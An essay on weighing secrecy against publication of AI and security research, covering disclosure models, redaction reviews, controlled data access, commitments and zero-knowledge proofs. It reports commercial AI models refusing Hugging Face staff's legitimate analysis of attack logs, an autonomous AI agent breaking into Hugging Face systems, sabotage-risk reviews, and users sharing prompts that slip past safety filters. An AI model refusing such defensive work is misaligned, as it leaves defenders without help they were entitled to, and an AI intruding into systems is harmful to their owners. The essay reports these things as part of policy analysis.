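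The latest Transparency Index suggests that many companies withhold information that has little to do with safety. Wan and colleagues gave the companies an average of about 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition used new criteria. That edition also covered several companies for the first time. The fall in the average therefore overstates how much a typical company changed. Some companies did become more secretive by this measure; Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31.

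The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and with what effects. Most of this would be of little use to a thief or a terrorist, but a company that expects copyright lawsuits has an obvious reason not to list its training data. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged only 30 points. They already let people download their main models, so it would be odd for them to argue that describing the models is more dangerous than releasing them.

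Academic researchers often don't say why they haven't released their code. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Researchers released the code for 21 of them and printed the instructions they had given the AI in another six. Only four papers cited security as the reason for withholding code or restricting access to it, and 23 didn't say whether the code was available. Eight papers offered a concrete countermeasure, but in four of those it was withholding the code.

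Four signs help distinguish a security reason for withholding research from a commercial one. The developer names a threat, such as a kind of attacker and what that person would do with the material. It withholds only the parts that would help the attacker. It sets a date for releasing the material or reconsidering the decision. It also lets a qualified outsider review what it has withheld.

| Case | Names a threat | Withholds only the layer concerned | Sets a date | Accepts outside review |
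|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, 2023 | Yes, exposure of private data | Yes | Yes, 90 days | Yes, by OpenAI |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes, fake news, impersonation and spam | Mostly | Yes, a review after six months | Yes, by university partners |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | No | No | Promised |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Only in general terms | No | Only after publication | Not of the code |

These signs are evidence about motives and can mislead. GPT-2 does well in the table although the danger was probably small, and information kept secret for commercial reasons may still be dangerous. A recipe for a weapon should never have a release date, though someone can still review the decision to withhold it every few years. For capability spillover, it also matters how the developer uses the result. A company that withholds a training method for fear of speeding up AI, but uses it in its own products, has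 slowed only its competitors.

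## How can the benefit of withholding be weighed against its cost?

A team that withholds a result for sincere security reasons can still prevent very little harm, because attackers may learn it elsewhere. Withholding may also keep the result from people who would have used it to protect themselves.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't otherwise have discovered it or learned it from another attacker. The most capable attackers don't need the paper and the least capable can't use it, so it most helps those in the "Goldilocks zone" between them. Who falls in that zone depends on what is disclosed. A new idea most helps a strong team that had missed it, code most helps a weaker team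 that couldn't have written its own, and a trained AI model most helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

Defenders also gain only from knowledge that is new to them and that they can use. Where the main defenders are large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers, they may well have found the result themselves. For defenders to benefit, an effective fix also has to be possible, somebody has to produce it, and it has to reach the people at risk.

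Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe say they should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This advice is sensible among colleagues who might all follow it, and it would have helped the AI companies that each excused their work on human feedback by pointing to the others. It is less convincing when the other group is a hostile government, which will ignore the field's norms.

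### Why software flaws often favour disclosure

Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks. The fix usually removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so an attacker may already know about a given flaw.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* examines that last point with a game between software companies, their users and a hacker. An update reveals the flaw it repairs, which puts users who don't install it in more danger. Disclosure can therefore be the best policy only if the hacker could have searched for unknown flaws with little effort.

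*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that became fully public with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier first attacks and spread attacks to more of the potential targets. According to the researchers' summary published by the LSE, the total number of attacks was still about the same because attacks on the fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. The researchers infer that full disclosure made defenders act faster. However, the number of attacks doesn't measure damage, and early attacks may be more damaging because fewer people have installed the fix.

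In other fields, the repair may be expensive or impossible. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. He acknowledged that the only complete solution was to replace those systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Decades of work have not produced a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, so a paper that helps someone make a dangerous virus may give defenders nothing comparable. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention research on enriching uranium. A centrifuge design brings a government closer to building a nuclear bomb without helping neighbouring countries protect themselves.

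They expect much misuse of AI to resemble these cases, because it exploits people's habits. In 2019 criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone and tricked a company into sending them money. Recognising people by their voices is useful, and no update can stop everyone from doing it. Software that detects AI-generated material gives limited help. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, which could both write fake news articles and detect them. When they removed the articles that the detector caught, those that remained were harder to detect.

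Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of publication, so a paper that would make misuse worse may still be worth publishing. They also wrote before AI models became good at finding software flaws. Research on that ability is a partial exception to their argument, since programmers can repair the flaws a model finds.

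### Swire's pit

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, asks separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, uses these two questions to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is "no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships.

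| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves nothing | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

The mutations described in the bird flu papers were of interest both to laboratories that monitor influenza and to anyone who wanted to spread it. Controlled access is the obvious way to handle such findings, but it works only if someone can identify the defenders and reach them. Armies can usually keep secrets from the enemy without depriving their own side, because they know who their soldiers are and can order them to act. Software companies often don't know who all their users are and can't order them to do anything.

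Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains why secrecy often fails in computing. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but he or his friends will walk around it next time. Hackers can easily attack the same software many times and tell one another what they learn, so its designers have to assume that attackers will find any hidden defense. A hidden camera can stay secret longer, because an intruder can come and go without learning where it is.

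Users can try thousands of prompts against an AI company's safety filter and share the ones that get through, so keeping the filter's design secret delays attackers only briefly. Secrecy may work better for the methods the company uses to spot suspicious accounts. Someone attempting a biological attack gets far fewer tries, each slow and risky, and a single success could be catastrophic. Secrecy about a biological weakness is therefore more valuable than secrecy about a software flaw, even if both would eventually leak.

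### Who has to wait, and for how long

Withholding something usually delays people rather than stopping them, and the delay is longest for those with the fewest alternatives. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyzes this for a developer deciding whether to let people download an AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence agency, might steal the model, build their own or wait for a competitor's. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer options, and most of them won't steal it. Opportunists would misuse the model if it were easy to get, but won't go to much trouble to find a substitute.

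Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. Sophisticated adversaries do so at a rate S of 0.95 per year, for an average wait of 1/0.95, or 1.05 years. Defenders do so at a rate D of 0.70 per year, for an average wait of 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Early access is worth more than late access, so the calculation discounts the future at a rate r. If a group finds a substitute at time T, its access from then on is worth e^(−rT)/r years. Averaging over all the possible waiting times gives

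Discounted access under restriction = rate ÷ (r × (rate + r))

With r at 0.10, immediate and permanent access would be worth 10 discounted years. Restriction leaves sophisticated adversaries with 9.05 years and defenders with 8.75, so it costs the defenders more. (Commey discounts more steeply, at 0.35, but the order is the same at any rate.)

A decision-maker may care more about what release would change by a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−rate × t), so on average release adds that fraction of the capability.

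| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted years lost through restriction | Share of capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | Extremely long | Nearly 10 | Nearly 1 |

Release seems to favour defenders over sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. If a given amount of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when sophisticated adversaries have it, defenders have an advantage of 0.11. That advantage disappears if opportunists as a group would do just 11 per cent as much harm with the full capability as sophisticated adversaries would.

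The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, which reduces what they gain from release, but the AI model is five times as useful to adversaries. Release therefore adds 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders. A developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, which Commey counts as a separate disadvantage of release.

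Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but opportunists may not bother. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent, the head start in 31, controlled access in 18 and minimal restrictions in 7. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 8 per cent of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and 32 per cent with a wider one.

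How often controlled access was best depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. It was best 2.5 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38 per cent of the time in the quarter with the most. The figure was 25 per cent where sophisticated adversaries were slowest and 13 per cent where they were fastest. Whether China already has an equivalent model may therefore matter less than how many people would misuse the model only if it were easy to get.

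Restrictions sometimes hinder defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its staff first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on the company's own computers. OpenAI later identified one of its unreleased models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible for the break-in. Commey cautions that the case doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how long this one delayed the work.

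### From AI models to papers

Commey's calculation is about AI models and needs adjusting for papers. Someone who downloads a model can use it as soon as he has a suitable computer, whereas someone who obtains a paper has to understand it and, in biology, do laboratory work. For opportunists, the last column of the table is therefore far too high, because they would gain access to the paper but only a small part of the capability. That makes publishing a difficult paper safer than releasing a comparable model, though the difference shrinks as AI models get better at explaining papers and filling in what the papers omit.

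Controlled access is also weaker for papers than for AI models. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but a scientist who has learned a method from a paper will still know it after losing access. The closest a paper can come to a built-in safeguard is leaving out a step, which may stop a beginner but not a specialist.

A paper divides into layers more easily than a model does. Its substitutes are different too, because another laboratory may make the same discovery independently. Withholding a paper also prevents outsiders from correcting it, a drawback that Commey's calculation doesn't isolate. If the result is wrong, defenders who received it privately may spend a year preparing for the wrong danger.

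### Giving defenders a head start

A developer or research team can give the material to selected defenders first and publish later. This helps only if the defenders put working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the publication date. If defenders finish at a rate m per year and publication comes after t years, Commey's formula is

Chance that protection comes first = m/(m + S) × (1 − e^(−(m + S)t))

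The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication. Suppose defenders take six months on average (m = 2), S is still 0.95, and publication comes after six months (t = 0.5). The defenders finish first with probability 0.52 and the adversaries with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.23 is the chance that neither finishes before publication.

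Doubling the head start from six months to a year raises the defenders' chance to 0.64. Doubling their speed instead raises it to 0.74, so paying for more engineers may be better than asking for more time. If defenders need five years on average, as they might for a vaccine, even an unlimited head start gives them a chance of only 0.17.

The formula treats the defenders as one organisation with a single job. But some defenders will be late, some will install a repair that doesn't work, and one may leak the material, so the true chance of protecting everybody is lower than the formula gives. Commey also notes that producing possible attacks often takes fewer resources than testing every repair, which would slow the defenders further as AI models find more flaws.

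A long head start can also make defenders slower. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long a public body should wait before disclosing a flaw that the software's maker hasn't repaired. The maker doesn't bear all of its customers' losses, so it tends to take longer to repair the flaw than is best for society. The public body can get the maker to work faster by shortening the wait. Immediate disclosure would expose everyone before a repair exists, and an unlimited delay would remove the pressure to produce one, so the best delay usually lies in between.

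In Commey's terms, m depends partly on t. If defenders with a year's head start work only half as fast as those with six months, their chance of finishing first is 0.44, compared with 0.52 for those with the shorter head start. This is a reason to set fixed deadlines, as security researchers commonly do. But a deadline speeds up a repair only when someone can make the repair and would be embarrassed or lose money by being late. Nobody is in that position with a new virus, or with a weakness in AI models that nobody knows how to repair.

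### Ten teams with the same result

Often several teams hold the same result, and any one of them can end the secrecy for the others by publishing, as Joliot's team in Paris did with fission in 1939. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much publication even if every team is careful and wants only what is best for everyone.

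Suppose ten teams hold a result that should stay private. Each judges independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten withhold the result is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 0.65. The most optimistic team in effect decides for everyone, and its estimate is likely to be further from the truth when there are more teams. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever has most overestimated the item's value.

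If six of the ten teams had to agree before anyone could publish, the probability of wrongly publishing would be only about 0.00015. Requiring all ten to agree would lower it further, but could also block a result that should be published. If each team has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to such a result, it stays secret with probability 0.65.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a result that should stay private | Chance of blocking a result that should be public |
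|---|---|---|
| Any one team can publish | 0.65 | Almost zero |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.00015 | 0.0016 |
| Any one team can veto | Almost zero | 0.65 |

A research project can acquire vetoes without anyone planning it. If the university, the funder, a commercial partner, a security adviser and the journal can each block publication, one overcautious person can stop a useful paper. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example of individual vetoes, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution.

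The middle row of the table looks extremely good because it assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams in a small field read the same papers and often share assumptions. If a shared misconception made all of them wrong 5 per cent of the time, a vote would fail at least that often, which is more than 300 times the figure in the table. A vote should therefore include people with different backgrounds, even if they know less about the subject.

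Voting also requires the teams to know about one another, and a team that announces its result to find the others may give away the secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a team which can't consult anyone should imagine how the others would vote and follow the likely majority, or require a larger apparent benefit before it acts. In one version of their model, a person who alone can act should do so whenever she estimates a benefit above zero, but if four people can act, each should hold back unless her estimate exceeds the size of a typical error. Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may decide works surprisingly well in their simulations, though they don't expect anyone to adopt it.

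Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this conformity. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most others with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

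Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the harmful ones. They also suggest counting the votes of people outside the group that can act, since many outsiders would have supported Ellsberg. The second reply is better because the people who hold a secret may share an interest in keeping it. Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that everyone wants the common good and disagrees only through honest mistakes. If publishing a result would embarrass the people who hold it, a majority of them favoring secrecy is poor evidence that it should stay private.

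### The value of waiting

A team that withholds a result can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. This favours waiting whenever the team might learn something in the meantime.

Suppose a result has a 92 per cent chance of being safe and doing 10 units of good, and an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous and doing 100 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100, or 1.2, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a six-month review could establish for certain whether the result was dangerous, and the delay would reduce the good done by a safe result to 9 units. The team would then publish only a safe result, and the expected value would be 0.92 × 9, or 8.28, almost seven times as much.

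Most of that gain comes from the review. If the team learned nothing in the six months and published anyway, the delay would reduce the expected value to 0.28. A team that wants to wait should say what it expects to find out and by when. Otherwise it will face the same choice in six months with the same information, and will probably wait again.

Delay can also do permanent harm. If the result would help doctors in an epidemic, some patients it could have saved will die during the six months. In the example, if waiting eliminated 9 of the 10 units of good, even a perfect review would leave an expected value of only 0.92, and the team would do better to publish immediately. Researchers may also build on a mistaken method for years because the team that found the mistake kept quiet, or a team may disband and lose material it meant to release.

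Secrecy isn't fully reversible either. If somebody steals a withheld result, the thief has it and the defenders don't, which may be worse than publication. An argument from irreversibility is therefore incomplete if it counts only the harm from publication. Commey's main example sets the loss from such theft at zero for controlled access. When Commey varied it, controlled access was the best policy in 26 per cent of cases where the loss was smallest and 13 per cent where it was largest.

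### What nobody has measured

All these calculations need numbers that nobody has. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, and the best evidence on each falls well short.

| Unmeasured quantity | Closest evidence | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| How long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute | In July 2026 AISI found that the leading downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier | A release date doesn't show when an attacker could use the model, and he might have stolen one sooner |
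| How long defenders take, and at what cost | Hugging Face switched to a downloadable model | It is one well-equipped company |
| How long defenders need to turn access into working protection | The White House started a clearing house for AI-discovered software flaws in July 2026 | Its announcement gave no repair times |
| How many opportunists release would enable, and how much harm they would do | Trials of novices using AI | They measure skill, and don't show how many people would want to attack |
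| How much protection wider participation adds, and whether attack is cheaper than defence | Studies of attacks on disclosed software flaws | They count attacks in one field |
| How often a company's controls block honest defenders, and for how long | The refusals that Hugging Face met | Nobody has recorded how common they are |

Someone judging a paper would also need to know how many errors outsiders would have found in it, which is hard to measure if they never see it.

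The people best placed to estimate the benefits and harms of withholding often have an interest in the answer. A company that sells access to an AI model earns money from restricting it, whether or not the restriction delays any attacker. A company that gives its model away may win customers from a competitor, while misuse of the model harms other people. Commey concludes that a developer's preference is a poor guide to what would be best for society.

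A reviewer can still make progress by asking how large an unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision. In the example of the six-month head start, if S is 0.95, the defenders have an even chance of finishing first only if they need no more than about six and a half months on average. If adversaries waited for a downloadable model to catch up, the lag that AISI found would suggest a rate of about 2.2, and the defenders would have to finish in about four and a half months. The reviewer doesn't know which rate is right, but the engineers who would do the work can probably say whether they could finish in four months. If they say it will take two years, six months of secrecy is unlikely to protect anyone at either rate.

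## What can be shown without publishing everything?

A team that withholds part of its work can still let outsiders check some of it. Navaie proposes four levels of transparency for AI safety research. On the first, the team publishes its code, data and results. On the second, it publishes them with the sensitive parts removed and records why it removed them. On the third, called controlled access, only vetted people, such as a team repeating the experiment, see the sensitive material. On the fourth, the team announces that the material exists, explains the delay, and releases it once the risk has fallen. A study on the third or fourth level can still satisfy Navaie's transparency principle.

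Navaie wants any team that withholds material to list what it withheld, justify the decision, explain who can get access, and name a condition for reconsidering. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, which publishes trial plans and side effects but not manufacturing routes. The comparison is a little generous, because drug regulators inspect the manufacturing and can refuse approval, while AI safety research rarely has an inspector with that power. Navaie's ladder also has no level for material that nobody should ever release, such as a workable plan for a weapon.

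### Redaction with an outside check

Only someone who has read both the full and redacted versions of a report can tell whether a gap hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both versions and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts.

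METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether its stated reasons were convincing, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one another, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR accepted these reasons and thought that publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even caused some harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in place, so readers know that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text.

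Some of the cuts did matter, because Anthropic had redacted the evidence of how big a step Opus 4 was from an earlier model, which METR needed to judge what Opus 4 could do. METR recommended a summary, so Anthropic disclosed in the final public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Readers still can't check the estimate, but they know what kind of evidence is missing and which claim depends on it.

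METR also relied on interviews and written answers, including responses to a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. It could not publish the checklist responses. This evidence was never in the report, so readers could not tell from the text that it was missing. Even a reviewer who has the full text of a report may not be able to tell what the company left out when writing it.

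In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had again seen the unredacted text, and it judged the cuts by the same four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

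METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared. METR's statement is weaker assurance, because METR was vouching for cuts to its own work. The same is true of its earlier report on GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, listed what that report had left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be right, but readers have to take METR's word for it.

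These reviews also depend on someone requesting them. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentator thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If outside review stays optional, the reports that most need it may be the least likely to get it.

### Controlled access to dangerous data

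Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch requests for dangerous genes. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software would miss. The software missed many of them, and the researchers helped its developers improve it before publishing.

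The journal Science published the paper without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the withheld material and sorts it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the working software. Anyone who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. IBBIS vets the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts how they can use the material and whom they can show it to. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for a successor if IBBIS closes.

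The bird flu papers had no such custodian in 2012. With IBBIS holding the data, outsiders know that a qualified sceptic could check the study, but not whether anyone has. A funder should ask how many people have applied, how many IBBIS turned away, how long decisions took, and whether anyone has repeated the analysis. If nobody applies, controlled access improves reliability no more than secrecy would. Vetting can also favour famous institutions, since a student in Nairobi may have as good a reason to study DNA screening as a professor at Stanford but find it harder to prove.

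IBBIS's arrangement covers the data from one study. In February 2026 a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed a broader system in *Science*, in which researchers would assign new biological data to one of five "biosecurity data levels". Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to data linking changes in a virus to traits such as how easily it spreads, because an AI model could learn from it to design more dangerous viruses.

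Some developers already keep risky data out of their models. The team behind Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on the genomes of many species, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. But those genomes are public, so someone else could train the model further on them. Grading therefore works only if someone assigns the grade before anyone publishes the data.

### The copy problem

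People who share a copy of a file lose control over what the recipient does with it. Andrew Trask and colleagues called this the copy problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), and they think it has no solution. IBBIS can penalise someone who leaks its data but can't recall the data. The problem also grows quickly with the number of organisations involved. If n organisations all share with one another, there are n(n − 1) flows of information, and each requires a sender to trust a recipient. Two organisations have 2 such flows, and ten have 90.

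Trask and colleagues add three problems that make this one worse. It is often hard to share one fact without sharing others, so a transcript that shows whether a grader was right also contains the hazardous answer. The owner could alter the material before showing it. And someone else has to oversee whoever enforces the rules on sharing.

"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" argues that people can reduce the problems of sharing information, even though a sender can't control how others use a copy once they have it. Under structured transparency, the parties arrange the sharing so that each learns only what it needs, which often means giving a reviewer an answer instead of the data.

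The team in the hypothetical chatbot study could do this with its transcripts. Suppose its graders wrongly passed four of the twenty chatbot users they counted as successful. A reviewer could visit the team's office, re-grade ten of those twenty transcripts chosen at random, and leave with only a tally of disagreements. She would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four mistakes. With five transcripts, the chance would still be about 72 per cent. The tally would give the public decent evidence about the scoring without any transcript leaving the office.

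She would still remember some of what she had read. The team might also limit her to questions it expected to answer well, so she should choose the transcripts and the question herself.

### Delayed release and its deadlines

Security researchers have the most practice with delayed release, which they call coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw publishes it once the maintainers have fixed it or a deadline, usually 90 days, has passed. According to Tech Brew, Google kept to its deadline in 2015 and disclosed a flaw before Microsoft could fix it. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

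AI has begun to shorten disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day limit for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, or sooner if a fix comes out. It aims for seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator and still publishes at the deadline. It generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after a fix comes out, so that users have time to install it.

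The number of flaws is a bigger problem than the length of the deadline. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some may not describe real flaws. But volunteers maintain much of this software, and a deadline doesn't give them more time. If they miss the deadline, publication exposes an unrepaired flaw to attackers.

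Until the details come out, an outsider can check only whether the finder is keeping to its own schedule. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck did this in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, about three weeks after Anthropic began publishing a ledger of its findings. He counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without being published, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. The ledger also lacked a flaw that Anthropic had already publicised, but Anthropic had listed it by November.

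Some flaws can't be repaired quickly. In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI explain that the weaknesses have always been present in the underlying mathematics. Engineers can't patch the mathematics, so everyone who relies on it has to move to different algorithms. The companies gave dates for moving their own systems but none for publishing their methods. A publication date would be hard to choose because the slowest hospital or bank may take many years to switch. Even after the switch, an attacker who had already copied encrypted files could still read them if a weak algorithm protected them. When a team can't promise to publish, it can at least set a date for reviewing the decision.

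### Proving that a document existed

A team can also prove now that it has a document and reveal the document later. The proof uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the digest or to make two files with the same digest.

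To make a commitment, the team adds a long random string to its document, computes the digest of the two together, and publishes only the digest. Later it releases the document and the random string. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and see whether the digests match.

The random string prevents guessing. Suppose the chatbot team committed to a sentence giving its success rate as a whole percentage. Without the random string, an outsider who knew the wording could compute the digest for every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

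A matching digest proves that the document existed when the team published the digest and hasn't changed since, but not that anything in it is true. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used digests in April to support Anthropic's announcement that its new model had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99 per cent of them were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could describe very few. It published digests for some of the others and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the documents could be empty.

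The ledger that Garrity examined extends this to 7,349 entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each committed document, including a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. The list doesn't mention a random string, but a report this detailed would be very hard to guess even without one.

A forecaster can abuse commitments by committing to both "the market will rise" and "the market will fall", then revealing only the one that turns out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a digest, so readers can count the entries it hasn't revealed. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders only ever see the digest and the date.

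Anthropic dates each commitment from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the digest. For anyone who doesn't want to rely on Anthropic, the earliest reliable date is when an outsider first saved a copy of the ledger.

A commitment would also help the reviewer who re-marks transcripts in the chatbot team's office. If the team had published a digest of the transcripts with its results, she could confirm that she was reading the same files. The digest wouldn't show whether the team had edited them before publishing it.

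### Proving a result without revealing the method

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a program that adds two private numbers. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can produce a proof that the program ran correctly and gave 5. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

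In March 2026, researchers from Google and other institutions used such a proof to support their finding that a future quantum computer would need fewer resources than previously thought to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof lets others verify the claim without seeing the details of the attack. The private input was the circuit, the list of operations the quantum computer would perform for a key step of the attack. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and confirmed that the circuit's resource use stayed below stated limits. The researchers were thus able to show defenders that they had less time to prepare than they had thought, without giving attackers the circuit.

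The proof was reliable only if the program that checked it was correct. Trail of Bits, a security company, found mistakes in that program and in April published a forged proof that Google's software accepted. The forged circuit appeared to use none of the most resource-intensive operations, although Google's circuits needed more than two million. Google fixed the program, and the mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes because Google had published the program's code, which is a good reason to keep checking tools open even when what they check is secret.

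The circuit didn't stay secret for long either. About two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that need similar resources. He had worked out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulates Schrottenloher and admits that the Google team hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

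Gidney, who found the original improvement, now thinks Google should have published it. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the proof whom to threaten. These are good objections, but they apply to any believable announcement of a dangerous secret, including the joint statement on cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof makes the announcement more believable, which helps defenders plan but also gives rivals more reason to look for the method. It is probably most useful when defenders need to act on the claim and the method would be hard to rediscover. In Google's case, careful readers of its earlier papers already had a good start on rediscovering the method.

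For most safety research, the main limitation is that a computer has to be able to check the claim. The chatbot team could prove that its scoring script, run on the transcripts it had committed to, gives success rates of 50 and 30 per cent. It couldn't prove that the novices were really novices, that the tasks resembled a real attack, or that the transcripts were genuine. Claims about what happened in a biology laboratory have the same problem. A developer could in principle prove that its AI model achieved a certain score on private questions, but such proofs have to cover every step of the computation, so they take a lot of computing power for a large model.

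### Combining the methods

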